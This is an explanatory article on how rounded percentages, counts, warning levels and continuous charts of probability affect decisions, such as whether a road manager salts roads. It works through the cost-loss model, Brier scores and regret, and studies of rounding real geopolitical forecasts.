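# How Rounding, Counts and Continuous Displays of Probability Change Human Decisions

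## What is a probability display, and what makes a decision based on it good?

A probability display is any means of showing someone how likely an event is, such as the percentage beside a rain cloud in a weather app, the colour of a storm warning, or the "3 in 100" on a medicine leaflet. The choice of display matters because displays differ in how much of the forecast they keep and in how readers interpret them. Meteorologists, psychologists, medical researchers and chart designers have all run experiments on this, but their results are hard to compare, partly because they measured different things. Some experiments tested whether readers understood the probability, others whether they trusted it, and only some whether they then made good decisions.

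A manager who keeps a town's roads open in winter reads a forecast every afternoon and decides whether to send out the salt trucks. Salting always costs money, while leaving the roads untreated costs a great deal if they freeze and nothing if they don't. Odbert and Shapland (2018), in *Decision Guidance with Probabilistic Road Forecasts*, set out the real version of this choice for the UK's Met Office, where the forecaster cannot be sure whether the road temperature will fall below freezing. In a laboratory game based on the same choice, LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gave students a virtual budget of $36,000 a month, charged them $1,000 for each night they salted and fined them $6,000 for each night an unsalted road froze.

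Suppose tonight's expected low is 35°F and the chance of 32°F or below is 22%. The manager could see that forecast in any of these forms (the warning scale is invented for the example):

| Display | What the manager sees | Values it can show | Outcomes to count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole percentage | "22% chance of 32°F or below" | 101 | No |
| Rounded percentage | "20%", to the nearest 10% | 11 | No |
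| Warning level | "Amber", for anything from 10% to 40% | 3 | No |
| Count | "22 out of 100 days like this" | 101 | Yes |
| Density plot | A smooth curve over temperature, with 22% of its area at or below 32°F | No fixed limit | No |
| Quantile dotplot | 20 equally likely dots along the temperature scale, 4 of them at or below 32°F | 21 | Yes |

The third column gives each display's resolution, the number of different values it can show. A coarse display, like the rounded percentage or the warning level, has low resolution. A bin is a range of probabilities that a display shows as one value. Rounding to the nearest 10% puts 16%, 22% and 24% in the same bin.

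People use the word "discrete" for two properties of these displays. It can mean that a display has few possible values, or that it presents probability as outcomes a reader could count, such as days or dots. A display can have either property without the other. A colour label such as "amber" has few possible values but nothing to count. An icon array, a grid of usually 100 symbols with the share that stands for harm coloured in, has symbols to count but can show any whole percentage. The 20-dot chart has both properties and the smooth curve has neither, so an experiment that compares them changes both properties at once. If people make better decisions with the dots, the experiment can't show which property was responsible.

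### When protection is worth its cost

What the manager ought to do with the 22% depends on money. The standard treatment is the cost-loss model, which *GenCast* (2023), a paper on machine-learned weather forecasts, traces to Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. Protection costs C, and the manager pays it whatever the weather does. Harm without protection costs L. If the probability of harm is p, going unprotected costs p × L on average, so protection is the cheaper choice when

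C < p × L, or equivalently p > C/L.

The ratio C/L is the action threshold. With C = 1 and L = 3, it is one third, or about 33%. At a 25% chance of ice, a manager who does not salt expects to lose 0.75, which is less than the 1 that salting costs, so the manager should not salt. At a 40% chance, the expected loss is 1.2, so the manager should salt. If L is 1,000, as it might be where the harm is a death, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and a 1% chance of harm carries an expected loss of 10, ten times the cost of protection.

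The right response to tonight's 22% therefore depends on the ratio of loss to cost. If the loss is three times the cost, the manager should not salt. In LeClerc's game the loss is six times the cost, which puts the threshold at 16.7%, so with that ratio the manager should salt. An authority that turns the forecast into one warning level for everybody has in effect picked one threshold for readers whose own thresholds differ. Whole percentages can also be too coarse when thresholds are low. Around a threshold of 0.1%, the only choices are "0%" and "1%". A true probability of 0.4% rounds to 0% even though, with L = 1,000, the expected loss is four times the cost of protection.

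The rule assumes that protection works completely and that the manager cares about the average cost over many nights. It also assumes that p is the probability of the event that causes the damage, and it is easy to use the wrong event. Yi and Seo (2026), in *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions*, analyzed 48 million minutes of readings from South Korean road weather stations. The road surface was at or below 0°C for 27.2% of that time, but there was ice in only 1.5% of those freezing minutes. A manager who uses the chance of a freezing surface as p when L is the cost of ice will salt far too often, however well the display presents that chance.

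### Judging the forecast and judging the choice

Readers can simply compare the stated probability with C/L, which *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) calls taking the forecast "at face value". At a stated 10%, everyone with a threshold below 10% then protects. This is sound only if the forecast is well calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If events forecast at 10% happen a quarter of the time, a user with a threshold of 20% will not protect, even though protecting would be the better choice. Checking calibration takes many forecasts. With only 60 nights, LeClerc had to group them, and found frost on about 11% of the nights with a forecast between 10% and 16%.

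Good calibration is not enough to make a forecast useful. If a town's roads freeze on 22% of winter nights, a forecaster who announces 22% every evening has perfect calibration and gives the manager no help in telling one night from another. The Brier score catches this. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, and lower is better. When the true probability is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score for that forecast is

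p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The first term does not depend on the forecast, and it is smaller for events that are nearly certain or nearly impossible. The second term is zero only when q equals p, so forecasters do best by reporting honestly. This is what Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) mean in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* when they call squared loss a "proper" scoring rule. Researchers can score people in the same way. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* applies the Brier score to participants' confidence in the flight paths they chose around storms.

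Greater accuracy in this sense doesn't always lead to better decisions, because the Brier score doesn't depend on the decision threshold. Suppose a manager should send trucks out when the probability is above 33%. If the manager mistakes 90% for 60%, the expected score rises by 0.09, but the trucks still go out. Mistaking 34% for 32% adds only 0.0004, yet it keeps the trucks at home when they should go out.

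Regret measures how good the choice itself was. It is the expected loss from that choice minus the expected loss from the best choice given the exact probability. In the cost-loss model, the right choice has a regret of zero and the wrong one has a regret equal to the gap between p × L and C. The 34% mistake, with C = 1 and L = 3, has a regret of only 0.02 because the two options have nearly the same expected loss so close to the threshold. At LeClerc's prices, a student who does not salt at 40% has a regret of $1,400, since the expected fine is $2,400 and salting would have cost $1,000. The regret is the same even if the night stays mild and no fine comes. A student who does not salt at 12% has a regret of zero, even if the road freezes and the student loses $6,000.

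LeClerc scored students on this shortfall rather than their final balance because luck affects the balance. In *Understanding clinical and non-clinical decisions under uncertainty*, Simianu, Grounds and colleagues (2016) also used expected values when they gave the game to 462 undergraduates, medical students and doctors. Participants who saw the chance of freezing alongside the temperature had an average expected cost of $1,017 a night, compared with $1,066 for those who saw only the temperature. If the study had compared final balances, random $6,000 fines could easily have obscured this $49 difference.

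"Timing" can refer to decision time or time of action. Decision time is how long a person deliberates before choosing. In *ERP Correlates of Verbal and Numerical Probabilities in Risky Choices*, 25 people took about 40 milliseconds longer to decide on gambles when words replaced numbers, but the share of risky choices at low and medium probabilities was nearly the same. Time of action is when a person acts as a situation unfolds, such as the hour a family leaves ahead of a hurricane. A person can decide quickly and still act too late. The cost-loss model has one forecast and one moment to act, so it doesn't include the option of waiting. Waiting can be attractive because earlier forecasts are less accurate, as LeClerc notes, but it leaves less time for protection.

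### Where the value goes

If the manager's choices over a winter show a lot of regret, the display may have lacked the information needed to choose well, or the manager may have misread it. An amber display, for example, doesn't distinguish 12% from 38%. Verbal labels are easy to misread. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 19 professional avalanche forecasters gave figures for the word "likely" ranging from 8 to 64 in 100. Numbers can be misread too. In *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2013) describe patients who hear that an antidepressant carries a "30–50% chance" of a sexual problem and think it will affect 30–50% of their own sexual encounters, when the doctor meant 30–50% of patients.

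Finally, the manager may read the figure correctly but choose badly by using the wrong probability threshold, which a better display of the number would not correct. LeClerc asked students afterwards how they had decided. Of the 155 who had seen the chance of frost as a percentage or a count, only two described anything like dividing the cost by the penalty. A minority reported a probability threshold, which averaged 31% with percentages and 27 in 100 with counts, well above the correct 17%. LeClerc warns that these recollections may not match what the students did.

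The three faults call for different remedies, and regret alone cannot separate them. Wu and colleagues offer a way to do it, the rational agent benchmark. They compare people with an imaginary ideal reader who sees the same display, knows how often each situation comes up, and always picks the action with the best expected payoff. Their own illustration is a salting task. The expected low is always 5°C, but the spread around it varies, so that the chance of freezing is 0.62%, 4.78%, 10.56% or 15.87%, each equally often. An unsalted freeze costs 100 points and salting on a night that stays above freezing costs 10. (Salting on a freezing night is free here, so the threshold is 1/11, about 9%, and not the 10% that the paper gives. None of the four probabilities falls between the two, so the results stand.)

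An ideal agent with no display knows only the average chance, 7.96%, so it never salts and scores −7.96 a night, which is the baseline. An ideal agent who sees the spread salts on the two riskier kinds of night and scores −5.69, which is the benchmark. The difference, 2.27 points, is the most value any display could add in this task. A display of only the expected temperature reads 5°C every night, so it leaves the ideal agent at the baseline and loses 100% of that value. A two-level warning that switches on only above 15% gives a score of −6.09, an 18% loss even when the agent uses it ideally.

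Wu and colleagues split the remaining gap, between real readers and the ideal reader of the same display, into two parts by asking how much an ideal agent could earn from seeing only the participants' answers. If the answers barely differ between a 5% night and a 16% night, even the ideal agent can do little with them. The participants failed to get the information out of the display, which is belief loss. If the ideal agent does well with answers that earned the participants little, the participants told the nights apart but used that knowledge badly, which is optimization loss.

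The division differs somewhat from the everyday distinction between misreading a display and choosing badly. Someone who doubles every probability has misread the display, but their answers still rank the nights in the correct order, so the error counts as optimization loss. A yes-or-no choice also doesn't show exactly what someone believed, since many different beliefs lead to "salt". Wu and colleagues therefore advise experimenters to ask for probabilities as well.

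The baseline is as useful as the benchmark. In an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues (2018), people used displays of a bus's uncertain arrival time to choose when to reach the stop. With the best display, half of the decisions earned more than 95% of the optimal payoff. But Wu and colleagues calculated that someone who always left at the same well-chosen time, without looking at a display, would have earned between 90% and 96% of the optimal payoff, depending on the scenario.

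Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that experimenters can call a choice flawed only if the participant had enough information to work out the right one, including how it would be scored. They examined recent studies of people making decisions with AI assistance. Of the 39 that drew conclusions about faults in human decisions, 10 met this standard in at least one condition. The other 29 may well have found real faults, but their participants could also have been solving a different problem from the one the researchers had in mind.

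### What an experiment can measure

Most research on displays does not score decisions. *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Laboratory Test Results*, a systematic review, sorts studies by a taxonomy from Ancker and colleagues that runs from perception to decision or intention to actual behaviour, and also includes memory. Perception covers both understanding, such as whether a reader can repeat the 22%, and risk perception, which is how large or worrying the 22% feels. Understanding and risk perception can differ even when the number is the same. Trevena and colleagues report some evidence that people, especially those with low numeracy (skill in using numbers and probabilities), perceive a risk as higher when it is shown as a count than as an equivalent percentage.

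How well people understand a probability does not fully determine how well they decide. *Words or Numbers?* (2025) asked people to price lotteries whose chances were given in either words or figures. When the chance of winning was high, prices clustered at the expected value of 150 pence if the chance was in figures, but varied widely if it was in words. Differences in how people translated the words into numbers did not explain the variation. People can also decide better than their stated probabilities suggest. Wu and colleagues reanalysed a fantasy-sports game by Kale and colleagues (2021), in which players used charts to decide whether to pay for a new team member and to estimate the probability that one team would outscore the other. Their decisions earned nearly as much as was possible with the information they had taken from the charts, while decisions based on their stated probabilities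 would have earned less. This may be partly because the probability question carried no reward and its answer was harder to read off the charts. Still, a researcher who had asked only that question would have underestimated how well the players decided.

Intention is what people report they would do. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, patients read about a trial with its risks given as counts, percentages or words, and roughly a third of each group were willing to join. The study had no money threshold for judging whether too many or too few were willing. *The Effect of Alternative Graphical Displays* instead compared decisions with the participants' own values. People who cared more about relief from a sore throat were more likely to decide, in a hypothetical choice, to see a doctor. The choice of graph also mattered. Among people with equal values, the odds of deciding to go were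 about 60% lower with a bar graph of how long symptoms last than with a graph of how many people still had symptoms on day three. Because both graphs were accurate, it is hard to call either group's decision mistaken.

Incentivised choice, where real payment depends on the decision, is the measure closest to what the cost-loss model describes, but its results can differ from those of every other measure taken alongside it. Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024), in *From Delays to Densities*, ran the salting game with a $3,000 penalty and compared charts, written text and a synthetic voice. Listeners trusted their forecasts most but made the riskiest decisions, leaving roads unsalted when the chance of freezing was above 33%. Readers of text chose about as well as readers of charts but felt less confident. A display can also change people's choices without improving their results. In *Decision-Making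 under Combinatorial Risk* (2026), participants who saw the full probabilities of each outcome chose differently from those who did not, but achieved no more successes.

Paying participants helps only if their pay depends on using the display. In the bus experiment, careful reading could raise an ideal participant's earnings by between 2% and 7%, which is a weak incentive to study the display for 40 rounds. Good choices in a paid game also may not carry over to participants' own work. Simianu and colleagues gave participants medical scenarios after the salting game and found no relationship between how they salted roads and how much risk they accepted on behalf of patients.

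## How much is lost when a probability is rounded?

Rounding a forecast changes a decision only when the exact and rounded figures fall on opposite sides of the reader's action threshold. A road manager who sends out trucks at 33% or above would leave them at home whether the forecast was 22% or 20%. Rounding 34% to 30% would change the manager's choice, but little is lost because the two choices have nearly the same expected outcome so close to the threshold. Mistakes from rounding are therefore fairly rare and mostly small, and a simple model gives their size.

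### The cost for an ideal reader

Suppose the forecasts are well calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that a night with a 3% risk is as common as one with a 50% risk. The display divides the scale into bins of width w and shows the midpoint of the bin the forecast falls in. The reader protects when that midpoint is above the threshold, t = C/L. Because the forecasts are spread evenly, the midpoint is the average probability in the bin, so no other rule based only on the display can do better on average.

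Mistakes can happen only in the bin that contains t. Take a threshold that lies a distance d above that bin's midpoint. The reader never protects in this bin, which is wrong whenever p lies between t and the top of the bin, a stretch of length w/2 − d. At each of those probabilities the regret is L × (p − t). Adding it up over the stretch gives the expected regret per forecast:

L × (w/2 − d)² / 2.

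A threshold below the midpoint gives the same result, except that the mistake is needless protection. The regret is greatest, at L·w²/8, when the threshold is at a midpoint, and zero when it is at the edge between two bins. The average over all thresholds is L·w²/24. Regret grows with the square of the bin width because wider bins make mistakes both more common and more serious.

With w = 0.1, the average is 0.0004 L and the maximum is 0.00125 L. At the $6,000 penalty in LeClerc's salting game, that is $2.50 a night on average and $7.50 at most. Three equal levels, with w = 1/3, cost 0.0046 L on average, or about $28 a night. (Ordinary rounding to 0%, 10%, 20% and so on has half-width bins at the two ends, but the averages come out the same for a reader who takes "0%" and "100%" literally.)

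An individual reader's loss from rounding can be far from the average. The correct threshold in LeClerc's game is 16.7%, the midpoint of the lowest third of the scale. Three equal levels would therefore be the worst possible three for those students, who would lose $83 a night. A manager whose loss is three times the cost has a threshold of one third, which is on the edge between two levels, and would lose nothing from the same display. A two-level warning also loses a reader nothing if its edge is at that reader's threshold. Higher resolution is useful when many readers with different thresholds share a display, or when the designer doesn't know the threshold. It may also matter more when a risk is rising, because a coarse display can delay when the reader sees it cross the threshold.

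In the same set-up, the gap between p and the midpoint is equally likely to be anything from −w/2 to w/2, so its mean square is w²/12. Rounding raises the expected Brier score by the square of this gap, so it worsens the score by w²/12 on average.

That is exactly twice the average regret when L is 1, and the relation holds beyond this model. A reader who sees q when the true probability is p makes a mistake only if their threshold lies between p and q. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the regret is L(p − q)²/2. So the Brier score measures the average loss across a population whose thresholds are spread evenly, even though it doesn't depend on any one reader's threshold.

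### Small risks and steps in odds

Thresholds are not spread evenly when the harm is grave. A reader with a 0.1% threshold may see a 0.4% risk displayed as "0%", and the formula barely reflects this problem. Its maximum for whole percentages is 0.0000125 L, about 1% of that reader's cost of protection. The figure is so small because evenly spread forecasts fall below 0.5% only once in 200 times.

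Someone who manages rare disasters sees such forecasts every day. Suppose their risks are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5%, so the display always reads "0%". If they take it literally, they never protect, and their regret averages 1.6 times the cost of protection per decision. If they knew that "0%" stood for an average risk of 0.25%, they would always protect, and their average regret would fall to 0.1 times that cost. Most of the regret comes from reading "0%" literally, so a label such as "under 0.5%" would be safer even though it is no more precise.

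Another remedy is to space the values evenly in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and equal steps in log-odds multiply the odds by a constant factor. The pseudonymous writer niplav (2023), in *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, argues that this is the natural scale for rounding. With 5-point bins, 96% and 99.99999% share a bin, just as 51% and 54.99999% do. But at 96% the event has a 1-in-25 chance of not happening, and at 99.99999% that chance is 1 in 10 million.

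Suppose two displays have 21 values each. One rounds to the nearest 5%. The other starts at 50% and halves the odds ten times, giving 33%, 20%, 11%, 6%, 3%, 1.5%, 0.8%, 0.4%, 0.2% and 0.1%, with mirror-image values above 50%. The odds display shows a 0.4% risk as 0.4% instead of 0%, so the reader with a 0.1% threshold takes precautions. But it is coarser in the middle, where it shows everything from 41% to 59% as 50%. For evenly spread forecasts, the odds display worsens the Brier score by about 0.0013, roughly six times as much as rounding to the nearest 5%.

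Percentage steps suit readers whose thresholds could lie anywhere, while odds steps suit readers with thresholds such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The choice of scoring rule also depends on the reader's thresholds. If an event doesn't happen, the Brier score barely differs between forecasts of 96% (0.92) and 99.99999% (1.00). The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so higher is better. It is −3.2 for the first forecast and −16.1 for the second.

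### Rounding real forecasts

Real forecasts are not spread evenly either. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured how rounding affected 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The questions came from tournaments that a research agency of the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The forecasters, who volunteered for a university team called the Good Judgment Project, answered in percentages.

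The researchers chose the numbers of bins to match the language of intelligence reports. Seven bins stand for phrases such as "unlikely" and "very likely", three for low, moderate and high confidence, and two for verbs such as "we judge", which imply only that something is more likely than not. The researchers replaced every forecast with the midpoint of its bin, so with three bins, any forecast above 67% became 83.3%. They then calculated the percentage change in each group's Brier score on each question.

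The table gives the mean change across questions, with the median in brackets. The first row is the even-spread model. In that model the unrounded score averages 1/6, and rounding into equal bins of width w worsens it by a fraction w²/2. "Superforecasters" are the people the project identified as its top 2% each year.

| Group | Brier score before rounding (mean) | 7 equal bins | 7 unequal bins | 3 bins | 2 bins |
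|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-spread model | 0.167 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 5.6% | 12.5% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.7% (0.9%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | 3.3% (2.4%) | 0.8% (0.9%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% (10.2%) | 6.1% (1.7%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

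Untrained individuals lose about as much as the model predicts, but superforecasters lose up to 45 times as much, mainly because so many forecasts lie near 0 and 1. A calibrated forecast of 2% has an expected score of only 0.0196. Rounding with three bins moves the forecast to 16.7%, which adds 0.0215 to the expected score and more than doubles it. A forecast of 50% stays at 50%, so its score doesn't change. Forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 made up 19% of the data, and rounding always moves them by half the width of a bin. When such a forecast is right, it has a perfect score of zero before rounding, so any proportional increase is infinite until its score is averaged with those of less perfect forecasts.

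This also explains why the means are so much larger than the medians. On a few questions the superforecasters' scores were tiny, and rounding made them many times larger. The median better represents a typical question, and it can be converted into a rough estimate of regret. A 55% increase on the superforecasters' median score of 0.032 is about 0.018, which means an average regret of 0.009 L if thresholds are evenly spread. That is about twice the model's figure for three levels, a much smaller gap than the one between 236% and 5.6%.

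Rounding made superforecasters less accurate in every part of the scale, so the loss is not confined to extreme forecasts, as Friedman and colleagues stress. But it is much larger for those forecasts. With seven equal bins, superforecasters' scores worsened by an average of 86% for forecasts in the two outermost bins and by only 1.8% in the middle one.

The result for unequal bins is the most useful one for anyone designing a display. These bins follow the scale that the US Director of National Intelligence adopted in 2015. Mellers gives its edges in *Returns to Precision* as 5%, 20%, 45%, 55%, 80% and 95%. If forecasts were spread evenly, these bins would cause twice as much loss as seven equal ones, because some of them are 25 points wide. With the superforecasters' real forecasts, the mean loss was 6%, compared with 40% for equal bins. A 2% forecast becomes about 3% on the unequal scale,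 while equal bins would turn it into 7%. Both scales have seven bins, but the unequal scale has narrower bins where more of the forecasts fall.

The researchers rounded the forecasts afterwards, and no reader saw the rounded versions. The study therefore measures how much information a coarse scale removes, but doesn't show whether people decide worse with what remains. The project also didn't assign some forecasters to answer in words or on a coarse scale from the start, which might have changed how carefully they thought. The forecasts were for events only 76 days ahead on average.

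In one respect the method makes words look better than they are, because it treats each phrase as the exact midpoint of its bin. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%. As Friedman and colleagues recount, the Chiefs' report to President Kennedy called this "a fair chance". Its author meant "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable. Rounding 30% to the midpoint of a bin would have done much less harm.

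In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012), Lehner, Michelson and colleagues asked people to read published political forecasts and write down the probability that each text implied. The three people who read all 14 documents agreed fairly well overall, with a correlation of 0.70, but one gave an average of 71% and another 62%. For a statement that Turkey was "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish safe haven in Iraq, the three inferred 70%, 30% and 50%. Scatter of that size adds about 0.027 to the expected Brier score, nearly three times as much as rounding to three equal levels adds in the even-spread model. That statement was unusually hard to interpret, however. On another, the three gave 90%, 90% and 85%.

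### Weak evidence and extra digits

People often round on purpose, to signal that a figure is a guess. When Barack Obama's advisers gave chances from 35% to 95% that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Obama wondered whether such numbers "disguised uncertainty". *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015), an earlier draft of the same study, describes the episode. But the CIA's original phrase, a "strong possibility", had hidden both a disagreement among officials and the reason for it. When Obama pressed for numbers, the agency's deputy director said 60% and another official said 95%. The deputy director explained that the agency's mistake about Iraqi weapons had made him more sceptical of circumstantial evidence.

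The argument against rounding to signal uncertainty is that it doesn't separate how likely the event is from how firm the estimate is. A reader who sees "20%" can't tell whether the forecaster means exactly 20%, has rounded 22% out of habit, or has almost no evidence. It is better to give the best estimate and then say how far more evidence would probably move it, which is the estimate's resilience. For example, a forecaster could say "22%, but the midnight update could easily move it by 15 points or more".

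A probability's resilience, meaning how little new information is likely to change it, matters when a decision can wait. Suppose the chance of ice is 22% on two nights. On the first night the weather is settled and the figure will hardly change. On the second, the midnight update is equally likely to show 4% or 40%. A manager who must decide now should make the same choice on both nights, because the expected loss depends only on the 22%. A manager who can wait and whose threshold for acting is 33% has good reason to wait on the second night, because an update to 40% would reverse the choice. Rounding both forecasts to "about 20%" loses a little accuracy and doesn't indicate which forecast is likely to change.

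Rounding errors also build up when someone multiplies estimates. If a disaster requires three steps, each with a 14% chance given the one before, its probability is 0.27%. Rounding each step to 10% first gives 0.1%, which is too low by almost two thirds.

The opposing view, which Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) call the "congruence principle" in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, is that people should state probabilities as finely as they can justify, and no more finely. By this principle, a poor forecaster's extra digits are noise, and resilience does not make them informative. The usual evidence is a passage from Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting*, quoted by Econlib (2015). When Barbara Mellers rounded forecasts, superforecasters lost accuracy even at the nearest 0.05, while regular forecasters lost little even at the nearest 0.2.

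This is weaker evidence than it seems. In the even-spread model, rounding to the nearest 0.2 worsens the Brier score by only 2%, even when the forecasts are perfect and every digit is informative. So we should expect a small loss from good forecasts as well as bad ones, unless many of them lie near 0 and 1. The figure for superforecasters may also be too strong, since the later chapter by Mellers and colleagues makes the more cautious claim that rounding to the nearest 0.10 causes a significant loss.

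Whether to keep the digits depends on how actual frequencies change within a bin. Suppose that events forecast at the midpoint happen as often as stated, and that each extra point in the stated probability goes with an extra β points in the real frequency. A perfect forecaster has β = 1, and pure noise has β = 0. For a forecast a distance x from the midpoint, the squared error is (1 − β)²x² without rounding and β²x² with it. Rounding therefore changes the expected Brier score by

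(2β − 1) × w²/12

on average. When β is above one half, rounding hurts. When β is below one half, rounding helps a reader who takes the figures at face value, because the digits exaggerate real differences.

The digits can still be informative in that second case. If β is 0.3, events forecast at 24% happen more often than events forecast at 16%, but by 2.4 percentage points rather than 8. A reader or a computer given β can shrink the differences to match, but would lose 0.09 × w²/12 if the forecaster rounded first. The defenders of precision are therefore right about forecasts that someone will correct or combine later, though their critics can be right about forecasts that go straight to a reader, at least when the forecaster is poor.

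The tournament data contain a likely example. Rounding ordinary forecasters' most extreme forecasts into seven equal bins improved the Brier score by 0.5% and the logarithmic score by 7.5% on the median question. Rounding moved these forecasts away from 0% and 100%, where some of them had been overconfident. Both the position of the bin and the noise in the digits may have contributed to the improvement, so the result doesn't give a value for β.

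### How many digits does a forecaster's record support?

The precision forecasters use doesn't show how much they need. In Mellers and colleagues' data, the average forecaster used between 22 and 30 different probabilities a year. Tetlock and Gardner report that people who forecast in single percentage points were more accurate than those who used multiples of five, who were more accurate than those who used multiples of ten, but this may be because careful people choose finer numbers. When Friedman and colleagues compared individuals with similar accuracy, those who more often avoided multiples of ten did not lose more accuracy from rounding.

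Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of bins that caused no statistically detectable loss of accuracy. Superforecasters needed 11.3 bins on average, close to the 11 values on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. One hour of training in probabilistic reasoning was associated with about 0.65 more bins, and working in a team with about 0.4 to 0.5 more. Numeracy and education made no clear difference. The average across questions was 6.1 bins, though 42% of the questions needed more than seven.

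These counts are best read as minimums. The researchers acknowledge that the test is more likely to detect a small loss when a person answers more questions, so the count can rise without any gain in skill. Even if the test detects no loss at 12 bins, a thirteenth might still be useful.

niplav tried to avoid bins altogether. Rounding can improve a score by luck, for example by moving a 75% forecast to 77% before the event happens, and in small samples this makes the results jump about. niplav therefore added random noise to the log-odds of each forecast, widening it until the average logarithmic score fell by 0.01. The less noise it took, the more precise the forecasts were supposed to be. The width came out at 1.50 for the Good Judgment Project's surveys, 1.28 for its prediction markets, 1.32 for the public forecasting site PredictionBook and 1.19 for another, Metaculus. niplav calls the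 units bits, but the worked example uses natural logarithms. In those units, a width of 1.2 spreads a 50% forecast over a range from about 35% to 65%.

The result of this test doesn't depend on whether the forecasts came true. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecast scores ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. The difference between the two scores is the log-odds. Symmetric noise leaves the average log-odds unchanged, so on average it lowers both scores by the same amount. If every outcome in the record were reversed, the width would stay the same. The width does depend on how extreme the forecasts are, because noise lowers scores less near 0 and 1. Perfect forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 1 would have a width of about 1.2, the same as Metaculus. The ranking of the four sources therefore doesn't show whose digits are worth keeping.

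A better test would estimate β directly, by subtracting the bin's midpoint from each forecast and checking whether events happen more often when the remainder is larger. Pooling all the bins requires far fewer outcomes than comparing single values. An analyst needs about 6,500 independent outcomes at each value to tell a true frequency of 20% from one of 22%. With evenly spread forecasts and bins 10 points wide, about 3,200 outcomes in all would estimate β with a standard error of 0.25.

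Most human forecasters still could not collect 3,200 outcomes. Someone who answered each of the tournament's 380 questions once would get a standard error of about 0.7, which is too large to distinguish perfect digits from pure noise. A weather model that forecasts for hundreds of places every night could reach that number within weeks, although in practice it would need more because neighbouring roads tend to freeze on the same nights.

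## Do people use precise figures, and what do they infer from them?

Extra digits can improve a decision only if the reader responds to them. Someone who treats 20% and 22% as the same number loses nothing when a display rounds 22% to 20%. Readers may also use the digits to judge the forecaster, taking a round number as a sign of guessing or a precise one as a sign of expertise.

### How people weight probabilities

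When people choose between gambles, they usually act as though small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. Psychologists call this probability distortion. One common formula, from the economist Drazen Prelec, gives the weight that a probability p receives in a decision:

w(p) = exp(−δ(−ln p)^γ)

The numbers δ and γ are positive and differ from person to person. If both are 1, the weight equals the probability. *A Quantized Representation of Probability in the Brain* (Tee and Taylor, 2020) illustrates the formula with δ = 0.9 and γ = 0.6. For a 1% chance, −ln p is 4.61. Raising that to the power 0.6 gives 2.50, multiplying by 0.9 gives 2.25, and exp(−2.25) is 0.105. A person with this curve treats a 1% chance as if it were 10.5%, a 50% chance as if it were 49%, and a 99% chance as if it were 94%.

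In the cost-loss model, someone who distorts probabilities this way protects when w(p), rather than p, is above C/L. If the loss is three times the cost, they start salting at a 25% chance of ice instead of 33%. At the prices in LeClerc's game, they would start at about 4% instead of 16.7%. But the students who recalled using a threshold in that game reported one near 30% on average. If they recalled correctly, something else raised their thresholds by more than the distortion lowered them.

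In *Words or Numbers?*, participants who saw the chances as figures showed the usual pattern of overvaluing small chances and undervaluing large ones. They asked for an average of 75 pence for a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning 200 pence, which is worth 2 pence, and 173 pence for a ticket with a 99% chance, which is worth 198 pence. Distorted judgments of probability probably don't fully explain these prices. Some people may have misunderstood the task, since participants in the top half of a numeracy test asked for roughly 40 to 60 pence less for the 1% ticket than those in the bottom quarter.

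Distorting probabilities may be a sensible response to mental noise. If someone has only a blurred impression of a probability, it makes sense to move extreme impressions towards the middle, because they are more likely to be mistakes. Juechems and colleagues (2020) argue that human distortions come close to maximising reward if decisions are unavoidably noisy. In two experiments they changed which distortion would earn the most reward, and people adapted. If this is right, designers can't look up a single curve that describes how people distort probabilities. Even a designer who knew the right curve would have to show people a number other than the forecast to cancel the distortion.

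How people learn a probability also affects how they weight it. People usually overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, but some researchers had reported that this pattern reverses when people see probabilities as relative frequencies. *Comparison of the Distortion of Probability Information in Decision Under Risk* tested this with two matched tasks. In one, participants chose between lotteries with stated probabilities. In the other, they chose whether to fire a "stochastic bullet" at a large target for a small reward or at a small target for a large one, after long practice had taught them how often they would hit each. The weighting curves differed significantly between the tasks, but the usual pattern still appeared in the target task. So the direction of the distortion doesn't depend on written numbers, but a curve measured with visual targets may not describe how people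 use percentages.

### Do people treat nearby probabilities as equal?

Nearby probabilities remain distinct after distortion. On the curve above, 20% and 22% receive weights of 30.2% and 31.5%, so a person could still respond to the difference. Tee and Taylor propose that people often can't respond to such small differences, because the brain stores probabilities in a limited number of categories. Their quantised-probability model first distorts a probability with Prelec's formula, then rounds the result to one of 2, 4, 8, 16 or more equally spaced values. With 16 values, each category is 6.25 points wide on the distorted scale, so 57% and 58.5% could easily fall into the same category.

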